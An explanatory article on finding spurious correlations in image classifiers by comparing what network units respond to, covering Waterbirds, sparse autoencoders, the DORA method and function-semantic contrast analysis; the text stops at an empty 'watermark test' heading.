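# Finding spurious correlations in neural networks by comparing what their units respond to

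## What is a spurious correlation, and what does a unit respond to?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Nearly all image classifiers are now neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. Training adjusts the weights used in this arithmetic so that the network gives the right answers for pictures that people have labelled, regardless of how it reaches them. Cows mostly stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a network can tell photographs of the two apart by the colour of the ground, and it will then call a cow on sand a camel. The link between green ground and the label "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct. A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated cue that a model relies on to make predictions.

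A shortcut doesn't lower the test score when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a good score is not evidence that the network is free of shortcuts. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have searched for shortcuts inside the network by comparing what its parts respond to.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

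Bird type and background together give four groups of unequal size. *ExMap* (2024), which uses the same data, lists the group counts, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table shows these counts beside results from *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) for one classifier on 1,000 of the test images.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy, normal input | Accuracy, background only |
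|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.6% | 90.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.5% | 30.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 77.0% | 34.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 98.2% | 97.3% |

If each group counts in proportion to its training images, the normal-input column averages about 96.5%. That is roughly the score a developer would see on a test set drawn the same way as the training set. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst, is 70.5%. For the last column the experimenters blanked out the segments that the model treats as foreground and ran the same model on the rest. It still gets more than nine in ten right where the scene matches the bird, and about one in three where it doesn't. (The masks are the model's own, so bits of bird may survive in some images.)

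Average accuracy can change little while accuracy on the worst group falls sharply. With ordinary training, which minimises the average error, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped after a single pass through the training data, the average fell to 93.8% and the worst group to 6.7%. But measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to record the background of every test image, so they must already know to worry about the background.

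### A cue in the data, in the network and in the decision

The background and label agree in 95% of the training images. This is a fact about the data, and counting is enough to establish it. A network *encodes* the background if a simple classifier could recover it from the network's internal activity. The network *relies on* the background if changing the background, but not the bird, changes its answer. People often confuse these three claims, but each needs its own evidence.

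Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can keep encoding a spurious feature while relying on it much less. Their Waterbirds network scored 73.8% on the worst group. It scored 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey, so it could recognise the birds, and the background had been causing many of its errors. They then took a similar network (74.9% on the worst group), froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set of images in which background and bird type were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. The earlier layers still encoded the background exactly as before, but the retrained last layer gave it less weight. This result depends on earlier training on a large photo collection. A network that started from random weights instead reached only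 53.9% after the same retraining.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's evidence for a class is close to the sum of the evidence from the bird alone and the evidence from the background alone. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out which cue determines the prediction when the two conflict, for a simplified linear model with unlimited data. Each cue gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of training images in which it agrees with the label. A background that agrees with the label in 95% of images has a weight of about 2.9. If the visible features of the bird agree in 90% of images, their weight is about 2.2, and the prediction follows the background. If they agree in 99%, their weight is 4.6, and the prediction follows the bird. So in this model, the shortcut is a result of training working as it should, because relying on the background improves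 predictions on the training data.

The simplicity of a cue also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network whose inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ. The third entry is a cue that nearly always equals the label. They proved that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once the network can use the cue to classify most examples correctly, little error remains to drive learning of the real rule, which stays suppressed. As the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% where cue and label agree and to zero where they disagree, even when the network has enough data that it would have learned the rule if there were no cue. The proof requires the share of examples where cue and label disagree to shrink towards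 zero. If that share is fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the cue.

### Why a person has to decide what is spurious

Under the definitions in use, software can't take a dataset and return its spurious correlations. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label, so someone must already have decided which attributes are non-predictive.

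Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that inputs and labels alone cannot determine which features are spurious. In their example, a label and two features, A and B, each take the value 0 or 1. A matches the label in 75% of cases and B in 85%. Such data could arise if A determines the label, with 25% noise, and B merely follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. They could also arise if B determines the label, with 15% noise, and A follows it, matching it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. B is spurious in the first case and A in the second, but when the halves are pooled, both cases produce identical frequencies for every combination of A, B and label.

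They tested this on handwritten digits, with shape as A and colour as B. A method that infers the halves from the data scored 67.2% on altered test images when shape was the real feature and 17.8% when colour was. A method that was told which half each image came from worked in both cases (66.4% and 84.7%). But then a person has chosen the halves, and so has also chosen which relations should hold across both.

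Which cue is spurious depends on the task, even when the pictures are the same. Kirichenko and colleagues relabelled Waterbirds so that the task was to name the background, which made the bird the spurious cue. The network relied on the bird, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 77.4% to 93.1% when the bird was removed from the pictures.

In practice, researchers call correlations spurious for different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the reasons given in 287 papers. The correlation was called spurious because it fails to generalise in 44% of the papers, because it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, because it does harm in 28%, and because a human wouldn't use it in 18% (a paper could give several reasons). Only 4% appealed to causation, which is the textbook definition in statistics. One of Bell and Wang's examples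 comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, where a picture labelled "tench" shows an angler holding up the fish. The angler is irrelevant because the list of classes includes "tench" but not "angler". Relying on context isn't always harmful. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious backgrounds, treats reliance on a cue as harmful when the cue alone triggers the class with no such object in the picture, and acknowledges that humans use context too. Software can therefore list possible spurious correlations, but someone who knows what the classifier is for has to review them.

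### Units and their top-activating images

A *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number per input. The units in the last layer are the *class outputs*, one for each class. The value of a class output before it is converted to a probability is called the *logit*, and it is the network's evidence for that class. The units in earlier layers are the *hidden neurons*. Many networks process an image in small patches, so a hidden neuron gives one number per patch, and averaging these gives a single number for the image.

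A class output's label gives its intended meaning, but a hidden neuron has no label. The usual way to find out what a hidden neuron responds to is to run a large set of images through the network and look at those that give the neuron its highest values, called its *top-activating images*. If these show ducks, gulls and empty lakes, all with open water, the neuron presumably responds to water.

Interpreting a neuron from its top images, the ones that activate it most, means guessing what a handful of pictures have in common. If every waterbird in the collection sits on water, a neuron for waterbirds and a neuron for water could have much the same top images, and studying those images more closely won't tell the two neurons apart. The top images also don't show how the neuron behaves at moderate activation values, where most of the data lie.

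Often the top images have nothing in common. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes individual neurons that activate on unrelated concepts, and *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) notes that single neurons often carry several meanings. The usual explanation is that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

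For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features: water as (1, 0), bamboo as (0, 1) and webbed feet as (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then responds to both water and webbed feet. An image with both water and bamboo would give (1, 1), which looks like a strong response to webbed feet, so the scheme works only if features that share neurons seldom appear together.

### Sparse autoencoders

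A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained on the activity of one layer of the first, that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the layer's activity as a few active features out of a large learned set. Let *x* be the list of *d* numbers that the layer produces for an image or a patch. In the basic version, as Olson and colleagues set it out, an encoder turns *x* into a longer list *z* of *n* features, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from *z*:

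$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* are what training adjusts, and *n* is much larger than *d* (8, 16 or 32 times, in their experiments). Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z \rVert_1$$

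The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, which pushes most of the values to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In a variant called TopK, the encoder keeps the *k* largest features and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly.

Each column of the decoder matrix is the pattern one feature represents. Suppose the toy layer has an autoencoder whose three columns are water, bamboo and webbed feet, and the activity is (0.71, 0.71). The decoder can rebuild this from water at 0.71 plus bamboo at 0.71, with a total penalty of 1.42λ, or from webbed feet at 1, with a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one that uses a single feature has the lower penalty.

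A feature is also a unit with its own top-activating images, and the hope is that these images share a single concept, while a neuron's fall under several. Olson and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges the ImageNet classes in a tree of broader and narrower concepts. For each unit, they took the classes it activates on, found the narrowest concept covering all of them, and measured the share of that concept's classes that activate the unit. None of the 61,440 original neurons reached 75%, but 593 of the 491,520 sparse features did. One late layer had features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Having eight times as many features as neurons doesn't explain the difference, because only six of an equal number of random directions reached 75%. Only about one feature in 800 passed, but the test is strict,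 since one stray class can ruin a unit's score. A feature for water or bamboo would also fail, even though a search for shortcuts needs such features.

Choi and Lim found examples of that kind using an autoencoder whose features represent backgrounds as well as objects. For instance, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on a beach and only 15% are under water. This is a correlation in the data, and it doesn't establish whether any classifier relies on sand to recognise turtles.

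### Why compare units at all

Heatmaps, the more familiar tool, colour the pixels of one image by how much they contributed to one prediction. If someone already suspects the background in Waterbirds, a few heatmaps that highlight the lake are useful support. Without a suspicion, they have to look through hundreds of heatmaps for a pattern nobody has described, and in a controlled experiment heatmaps did little to expose shortcuts that people hadn't been told about. A unit's values over a whole dataset summarise its responses to thousands of images. If the class output for "waterbird" rises and falls with a feature for open water, the network may be relying on the background, even if nobody had thought of water before. A computer can also measure how differently two units respond, their *functional distance*, for every pair and flag the most unusual pairs for a person to check.

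## How is it measured whether two units respond to the same things?

To compare two units, a researcher runs the same images through the network and records each unit's value for each image. With *N* images, each unit has a list of *N* numbers, and the researcher measures how similar the two lists are. Raw values are hard to compare because one unit may range from 0 to 2 and another from −10 to 40, so researchers usually *standardise* them first. They subtract the unit's average over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from that average. A standardised value of 3 then means three standard deviations above average for any unit.

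### Correlation over a whole dataset

The Pearson correlation ρ of two units is the average product of their standardised values. It is 1 if the units rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, convert it into a distance:

$$d_P = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The Pearson distance is 0 when ρ = 1, about 0.707 when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = −1. It is the straight-line distance between the two standardised lists, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Spearman distance uses the same formula, but first replaces each value with its rank, so the highest of 1,000 values counts as 1,000 however far it lies above the next one. This prevents a handful of huge values from dominating the correlation, as they can with Pearson.

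This kind of robustness, usually an advantage in statistics, can be a drawback when comparing units, because many units are close to inactive on most images and the few large values are the interesting part. Suppose two units both give values around 10 on the same 10 images out of 1,000, and unrelated values scattered around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, on the other 990. The units clearly have something in common, and their Pearson correlation is about 0.5. But their Spearman correlation is only about 0.03, because the ranks of the other 990 images are unrelated and each counts just as much.

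Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same weakness in a related task, measuring how well a concept such as "dog" matches a unit. They started from the correct labels and either deleted half of them at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Pearson correlation dropped for more than 99% of units in both tests, but Spearman correlation dropped for only 64% and 49% respectively. They explain that the Spearman score depends mostly on the many images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. These tests don't compare two units, but the explanation applies to any pair of lists in which most entries are uninformative.

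Like top images, a Pearson correlation can't separate a unit for waterbirds from a unit for water if waterbirds and water nearly always appear together. Someone looking for shortcuts also needs to see which images produced the correlation, and a single number computed from 50,000 images doesn't show that.

### The Extreme-Activation distance

Bykov and colleagues designed their own measure, the *Extreme-Activation distance*, to depend on a few images per unit that a person can look at. For two units *i* and *j*, it is computed as follows.

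1. Standardise the values of each unit over the dataset.
2. Split the dataset into *n* blocks of *d* images.
3. For each unit, take the image in each block that gives the highest value. This yields *n* top-activating images per unit.
4. Average the values of both units over the top images of *i*. The two averages form a vector, *r<sub>ij</sub>*. Do the same over the top images of *j* to get *r<sub>ji</sub>*.
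5. Take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and convert it into a distance:

$$d_{EA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}$$

The dataset is divided into blocks because the single image with the highest value can be misleading. For example, in ResNet18, a small, widely used image network trained here on ImageNet, the image with the highest value on the "Siberian husky" output belongs to the class "dogsled" and shows several dogs. Taking the highest image from each block gives *n* separate samples of a very high value. The block size *d* determines how high these values are, since the best of 50 images is typically in the top 2% of the dataset and the best of 500 in the top 0.2%.

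Suppose unit 1 averages 6 and unit 2 averages 2 on unit 1's top images, while unit 1 averages 1.5 and unit 2 averages 5 on unit 2's top images. The vectors are (6, 2) and (1.5, 5). Their dot product is 6 × 1.5 + 2 × 5 = 19, and their lengths are √40 ≈ 6.32 and √27.25 ≈ 5.22, so the cosine is 19 / (6.32 × 5.22) ≈ 0.58. The distance is √(0.42 / 2) ≈ 0.46. Each unit is clearly above its average on the other's top images, but well below its level on its own top images.

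A distance of 0 means that the vectors point the same way, so both sets of images activate the two units in the same proportion. If each unit stays at its average on the other's top images, the vectors are perpendicular, such as (6, 0) and (0, 5), and the distance is 0.707. A distance of 1 requires vectors such as (5, −5) and (−5, 5), where each unit's top images lower the other unit's activation as far below average as they raise its own above average. Unrelated units therefore have a distance of 0.707, as with the Pearson distance, and a distance well below that suggests a shared feature.

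In a second version, the vector for unit *i* holds the average activation of every unit in the layer over the top images of *i*, instead of just two averages. In ResNet18's output layer, this vector has 1,000 entries. Two units are close if their top images produce similar patterns of activation across the layer.

With pairwise vectors, "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" point in almost the same direction, while "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier" are perpendicular. "Zebra" and "lionfish" are closer than their meanings suggest because both animals have black and white stripes, as their top images show. "Broom" and "safe" are also unexpectedly close. Brooms and safes share no visible features, so this closeness suggests a shortcut. The images that strongly activate both outputs contain watermarks, which are probably that shortcut.

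A unit that responds to two unrelated things will have top images of both kinds, and the averaging in step 4 mixes them. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it, and they note that other distances between units share it.

### Synthetic images

All of this works only if the dataset contains what the unit responds to. Bykov and colleagues give an example from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, using a very large dataset it did not release. The ImageNet photographs that most activate unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of one CLIP network suggest no clear concept, but an image generated to activate the unit looks like something from *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so searching it would not have revealed this.

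To generate such an image, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes it in whatever direction raises the unit's value. Without further constraints, this produces patterns that activate the unit but look like static. To avoid this, Bykov and colleagues adjust the image's frequencies instead of its individual pixels, and randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step. Different starting noise leads to different images, so one unit can have several. The synthetic Extreme-Activation distance is calculated in the same way as the photograph-based one, except that it uses these images and omits standardisation, because there is no dataset average to subtract.

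That omission can make units look more similar than they are. Take the two units from the worked example and suppose that their raw averages are 10 instead of 0. The vectors become (16, 12) and (11.5, 15), the cosine rises to 0.96 and the distance falls from 0.46 to 0.14, though the units behave exactly as before. Units that follow a ReLU have no negative values, so the angle between their vectors can't exceed 90 degrees and the distance can't exceed 0.707. A unit suppressed by another's images then looks the same as one that is merely unaffected. In practice the effect seems limited. On ResNet18's class outputs, the angles from synthetic images were generally close to those from photographs. The match was best when both sets of images were as extreme as possible, with the program run for many steps and the photographs taken from large blocks.

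### DORA

DORA, short for Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis, is the search procedure that uses the synthetic distance. The user picks a layer, generates a few images for each unit and computes the distance between every pair of units. A program called UMAP then draws the units on a flat map, where units with a small synthetic distance between them mostly lie near each other. An outlier detector flags units that are unusually far from the rest, and a person looks at their images.

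The reasoning is that the classes in a dataset have much in common with each other but little with an artefact such as a watermark or a hospital's marker on an X-ray. A unit that detects such an artefact should therefore differ from the other units in what it responds to.

The main experiments detected outliers with the *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded the area around a unit is with how crowded it is around the unit's nearest neighbours. The user chooses in advance what share of the units to flag. At 1%, the method flags about five units in a layer of 512, whether the layer contains fifty artefact detectors or none, so the number of flagged units doesn't indicate how many shortcuts there are.

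### Tests with known answers

Bykov and colleagues first checked whether units for similar concepts are close. Class outputs are convenient for this because their intended concepts are known. For eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they computed the distances between all class outputs and correlated them with the *semantic distance* between the classes, meaning how far apart two concepts are according to a source other than the model. They used four semantic distances, three of which count steps in the WordNet tree in different ways. The fourth comes from Word2Vec, a program that represents words based on which other words appear near them in text. They call this alignment with human judgment, although no people rated any concepts.

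For the second test, they trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs and the ten classes of MNIST, which are white handwritten digits on a black background. They then gave five outlier detectors only the distances between the 210 class outputs and measured how well each detector picked out the digits. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random digit output ranks as more of an outlier than a random photograph output, so guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

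| Distance | Agreement with meaning, ImageNet | Agreement with meaning, CIFAR-100 | Finding the digits (mean AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Extreme-Activation, photographs, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Extreme-Activation, photographs, whole layer | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Extreme-Activation, synthetic, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
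| Extreme-Activation, synthetic, whole layer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The whole-layer distance with photographs agreed best with meaning in all 16 networks. The comparison somewhat favored it, because Bykov and colleagues had chosen its settings by their agreement with the same four semantic distances, while Pearson correlation has no settings to choose. But they chose the settings on only one network, and the distance also agreed best on the other 15. The synthetic distances, which need no data, did somewhat worse than Pearson correlation.

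Agreement with meaning is a check that the distance measures something sensible, but maximising it would be a mistake. If a network uses watermarks to recognise both brooms and safes, a good functional distance should place the two classes closer together than WordNet does. The contrast score, covered in the next section, is built on differences like this one.

The digit results depend heavily on the outlier detector. With Pearson distances, the local outlier factor scored 0.53, which is close to guessing, while another detector scored 1.00. The local outlier factor scored 0.87 with whole-layer synthetic distances, the combination used on ResNet18 below. The planted anomaly is also easy to find, because white digits on black look nothing like photographs, whereas a watermark in real data sits on top of an ordinary picture. And because the digit outputs are meant to detect digits, the test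 shows that the method can find units with unusual content, but not that it can find shortcuts.

### Outliers in pretrained networks

Bykov and colleagues then applied DORA to the late hidden layers of four networks that developers commonly download and build on. The table gives the outliers from the first run on each network and how many of them responded to written text.

| Network | Units in the layer | Outliers flagged | Text detectors among them |
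|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

In ResNet18, the synthetic images for unit 154 contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test whether the unit responds to such characters, the researchers took 998 ImageNet photographs and made a copy of each with seven random Chinese characters placed on it. Unit 154 separated the marked copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Several of its neighbours on the map were also sensitive to the characters, though the detector hadn't flagged them. When the researchers fed the synthetic images of this cluster back into the network, it mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". This is some evidence that the units affect the network's decisions, but the images are very different from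 those it would process in use.

In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 outliers had the same kind of pattern, and they too had sensitive neighbours. In DenseNet121, one of the ten outliers, unit 768, detects Chinese characters. Flagging 3.5% of units instead of 1% gave 35 outliers, including unit 427, which responds to Latin letters.

Both DenseNet121 units kept their sensitivity after the researchers retrained all of the network's weights on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. Unit 427 detected Latin text with an AUC of 0.84 before retraining and 0.81 afterwards. Both units were also still outliers. A hospital that adapts a network of this kind may therefore inherit detectors for marks that have nothing to do with its patients. The experiment didn't test whether the X-ray classifier used the two units for any diagnosis.

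In CLIP, the strongest outlier, unit 1865, responds to white images and white backgrounds. The other five outliers seemed to respond to rare but natural things, and Bykov and colleagues could not call these units undesirable. The map was more informative than the outliers. It had a cluster of units for pornographic images and another for places in Asia, with units for India, China and Japan close together.

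### Are outliers shortcuts?

Across the four networks, DORA flagged 35 units in its first runs, and the researchers identified six as text detectors. This shortlist is useful to someone who would otherwise have to look at all 4,864 units. But most of the flagged units were not identified as artefact detectors, and the CLIP outliers suggest that some represent something unusual. A unit that detects a rare animal, for example, would also be an outlier, even though nothing is wrong with it.

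A unit that detects text isn't necessarily a shortcut. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested class outputs with several scripts. The outputs most sensitive to Latin letters belonged to classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue, but the classes most sensitive to Chinese characters had no such connection with text. Unit 427 in DenseNet121 may therefore be a legitimate feature on ImageNet and become a problem only when someone uses the network on X-rays.

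The more serious problem is that a shortcut can be too common to be an outlier. DORA assumes that artefact detectors are rare, and its paper acknowledges that it may miss them if they are widespread. *Mark My Words* found that in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs are sensitive to Chinese watermarks. A property shared by more than a quarter of a layer doesn't make any unit unusual. The same problem arises in hidden layers because several neurons often represent the same concept, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out. On ResNet18, the local outlier factor used 20 neighbours. If a layer had 30 near-identical watermark detectors, the 20 nearest neighbours of each would all be other watermark detectors, so none would look unusual. The cluster around unit 154 was found because one member happened to be an outlier and a person then looked at the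 units near it.

Backgrounds are an even worse fit. A large share of the Waterbirds pictures contain water, and a unit that responds to water would fit in with units for beaches, boats and ducks, so the only anomalous thing about it would be how the classifier uses it.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) crop each unit's top images to the part that activates it, pass them through a CLIP-type model and average the results. This gives each unit a position in a space that also contains text, so a user can type "watermark" and get the nearest units. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, this search returned units for watermarks and other overlaid text. The search doesn't require these units to be outliers, so it works however many there are, but the user has to think of watermarks first. The cosine between two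 units' positions can also be used to compare them, even if they come from different networks. It measures whether their top images are similar in meaning, but units with similar images may still behave differently. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which are similar in meaning but may be used very differently by a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

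### What the top images leave out

The Extreme-Activation distance and SemanticLens characterise a unit by the images that activate it most. Bykov and colleagues concede that this may be an oversimplification, since it ignores images that activate the unit moderately or push its activation below average. But they say the distance works well in practice, particularly for units whose activations can't be negative. Later measurements strengthen the concern about oversimplification.

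Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn (an *ablation*) and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. A unit's top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for only 77%. The top 15 have roughly nine times the effect of 15 average images, but there are so few of them that nearly all of a unit's effect falls on other images.

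A unit's lower values can also correspond to different things than its highest values. Unit 136 in that network responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs. Someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow unit and have no reason to examine what it contributes to the dog classes.

The most direct evidence for shortcuts comes from O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a small network to name white shapes on a black background, using images in which squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. This rule held for about 60% of the training images, compared with a third by chance. The six images with the highest values on the "square" output were all large squares, and their positions didn't reveal the rule.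 Of six images drawn from those with outputs near zero, three were other shapes on the left and two were squares that weren't on the left.

This makes sense if the effects of the cues roughly add together, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for birds and backgrounds. For a heart on the left, position pushes the result up and shape pushes it down, so it ends in the middle. Because the cues conflict, their separate effects become visible. Six images are a small sample, but O'Mahony and colleagues saw the same pattern when the rule was stronger, and then used it on real photographs.

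For Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the researchers kept only training images with middling values on the class outputs. They removed those with doubtful labels, grouped the rest by similarity and had a person look briefly at each group. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men, one group consisted of blond people with masculine features. Retraining the last layer on a balanced selection from these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.4% to 90.9% on CelebA. An earlier method, which grouped all the images instead of only the middle range, reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the comparison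 suggests that the informative images are in the middle range.

O'Mahony and colleagues looked only at class outputs, where a value near zero means the network is undecided. They left hidden layers, whose neurons have no such value, to future work. They also examined one output at a time, so their results don't show that a distance computed from middling images would be better at finding shortcuts.

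Shared negative responses are also hard to detect. *Mark My Words* found class outputs that reliably fall when an image has a Chinese watermark. Two such outputs are both sensitive to watermarks, but watermarked images will seldom be among the top images of either, so the Extreme-Activation distance will miss the connection. A Pearson correlation over the whole dataset can detect it if enough images have watermarks, but it won't show which images to look at.

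## How does comparing function with meaning single out suspicious pairs of classes?

Two units can have a small functional distance because their classes are really alike, as with huskies and malamutes, or because images of both classes share a watermark, as is probably the case for brooms and safes. Anyone who knows the words can see that the second pair is odd, but a network with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of outputs, far too many to read through. In *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023) proposed ranking the pairs by how much the functional distance between the outputs disagrees with the semantic distance between the classes.

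### Four kinds of pairs

Each distance can be small or large, which gives four combinations.

| Functional distance | Semantic distance | Example | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute | Related things look alike |
| Large | Large | Siberian husky and aircraft carrier | Unrelated things look different |
| Large | Small | Waterbird and landbird | Training has separated two relatives |
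| Small | Large | Broom and safe | Something other than the objects links the classes |

Bykov and colleagues focus on pairs of classes whose units respond similarly even though the classes differ in meaning, because the similarity often comes from something other than the objects themselves.

Contrast analysis gives a low score to pairs of classes that behave differently despite similar meanings, since a classifier is supposed to tell related classes apart. It can therefore overlook a shortcut that makes the outputs of related classes differ. For example, a network trained on Waterbirds separates its two classes partly by the background, but the pair gets a low score.

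### The Wu-Palmer distance

The semantic distance has to come from outside the model, and it shouldn't itself depend on spurious correlations. Bykov and colleagues take it from the WordNet tree, which already includes every ImageNet class. The *Wu-Palmer distance* between two concepts *a* and *b* depends on the depths of *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* is the narrowest category that contains both *a* and *b*. A concept's depth is its number of steps from the root, the single concept at the top of the tree.

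$$d_{WP}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

If *a* is at depth 8, *b* at depth 10 and *c* at depth 4, the distance is 1 − 8/18 ≈ 0.56. A concept is at distance 0 from itself, and two concepts that share only the root are at distance 1.

Wu-Palmer distance depends on the depth of the shared category *c* as well as the number of steps from *a* up to *c* and down to *b*, which is 10 here. Two concepts directly below a shared category at depth 9 are at distance 1 − 18/20 = 0.10, while two directly below a category at depth 2 are at distance 1 − 4/6 ≈ 0.33, though both pairs are two steps apart. Counting only the steps would be simpler, but it would treat all steps as equal, although a step near the root may separate animals from vehicles and a step far down may separate two terriers.

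In their earlier work on DORA, Bykov and colleagues also used the Leacock-Chodorow distance, which simplifies to the logarithm of the step count plus one. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the pairs, and the contrast score uses only this order, so Leacock-Chodorow and plain step counting would produce identical scores.

### From two distances to one score

Subtracting one distance from the other directly would mean little, because they have different scales. Functional distances between unrelated outputs are around 0.707, for instance, while unrelated concepts can be at a Wu-Palmer distance of 1. Bykov and colleagues therefore convert each distance to a percentile, the share of all pairs whose distance is no larger. The *contrast score* of a pair is

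$$\text{contrast} = \text{percentile of semantic distance} - \text{percentile of functional distance}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that two outputs are much more similar in behaviour than their classes are in meaning.

The two units in the worked example of the Extreme-Activation distance had a functional distance of 0.46. Suppose their classes are the concepts *a* and *b* above, which have a semantic distance of 0.56. If 1% of all pairs have a functional distance of 0.46 or less, and 45% have a semantic distance of 0.56 or less, the pair's contrast score is 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44.

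Even a score well below 1 can be informative. In DenseNet-161, a larger relative of DenseNet121, "diaper" and "rocking chair" scored only 0.35, yet they shared a cue, the presence of a child. Bykov and colleagues had limited that search to the 1% of pairs closest in function, so this pair's semantic percentile must be between 0.35 and 0.36, which means that nearly two thirds of all class pairs are further apart in meaning.

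A high contrast score doesn't guarantee that a pair's outputs are unusually close. A pair with a semantic percentile of 0.94 and a functional percentile of 0.50 also scores 0.44, although its outputs are no closer than those of a typical pair. If the two percentiles were unrelated, about 16% of all pairs, or 78,000, would score above 0.44. The true number is lower because the distances are correlated (in DenseNet-161, the correlation averaged 0.49 across the four semantic distances used for DORA), but many such pairs would remain. Bykov and colleagues therefore keep only the functionally closest pairs and then rank those by contrast score.

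### The watermark test

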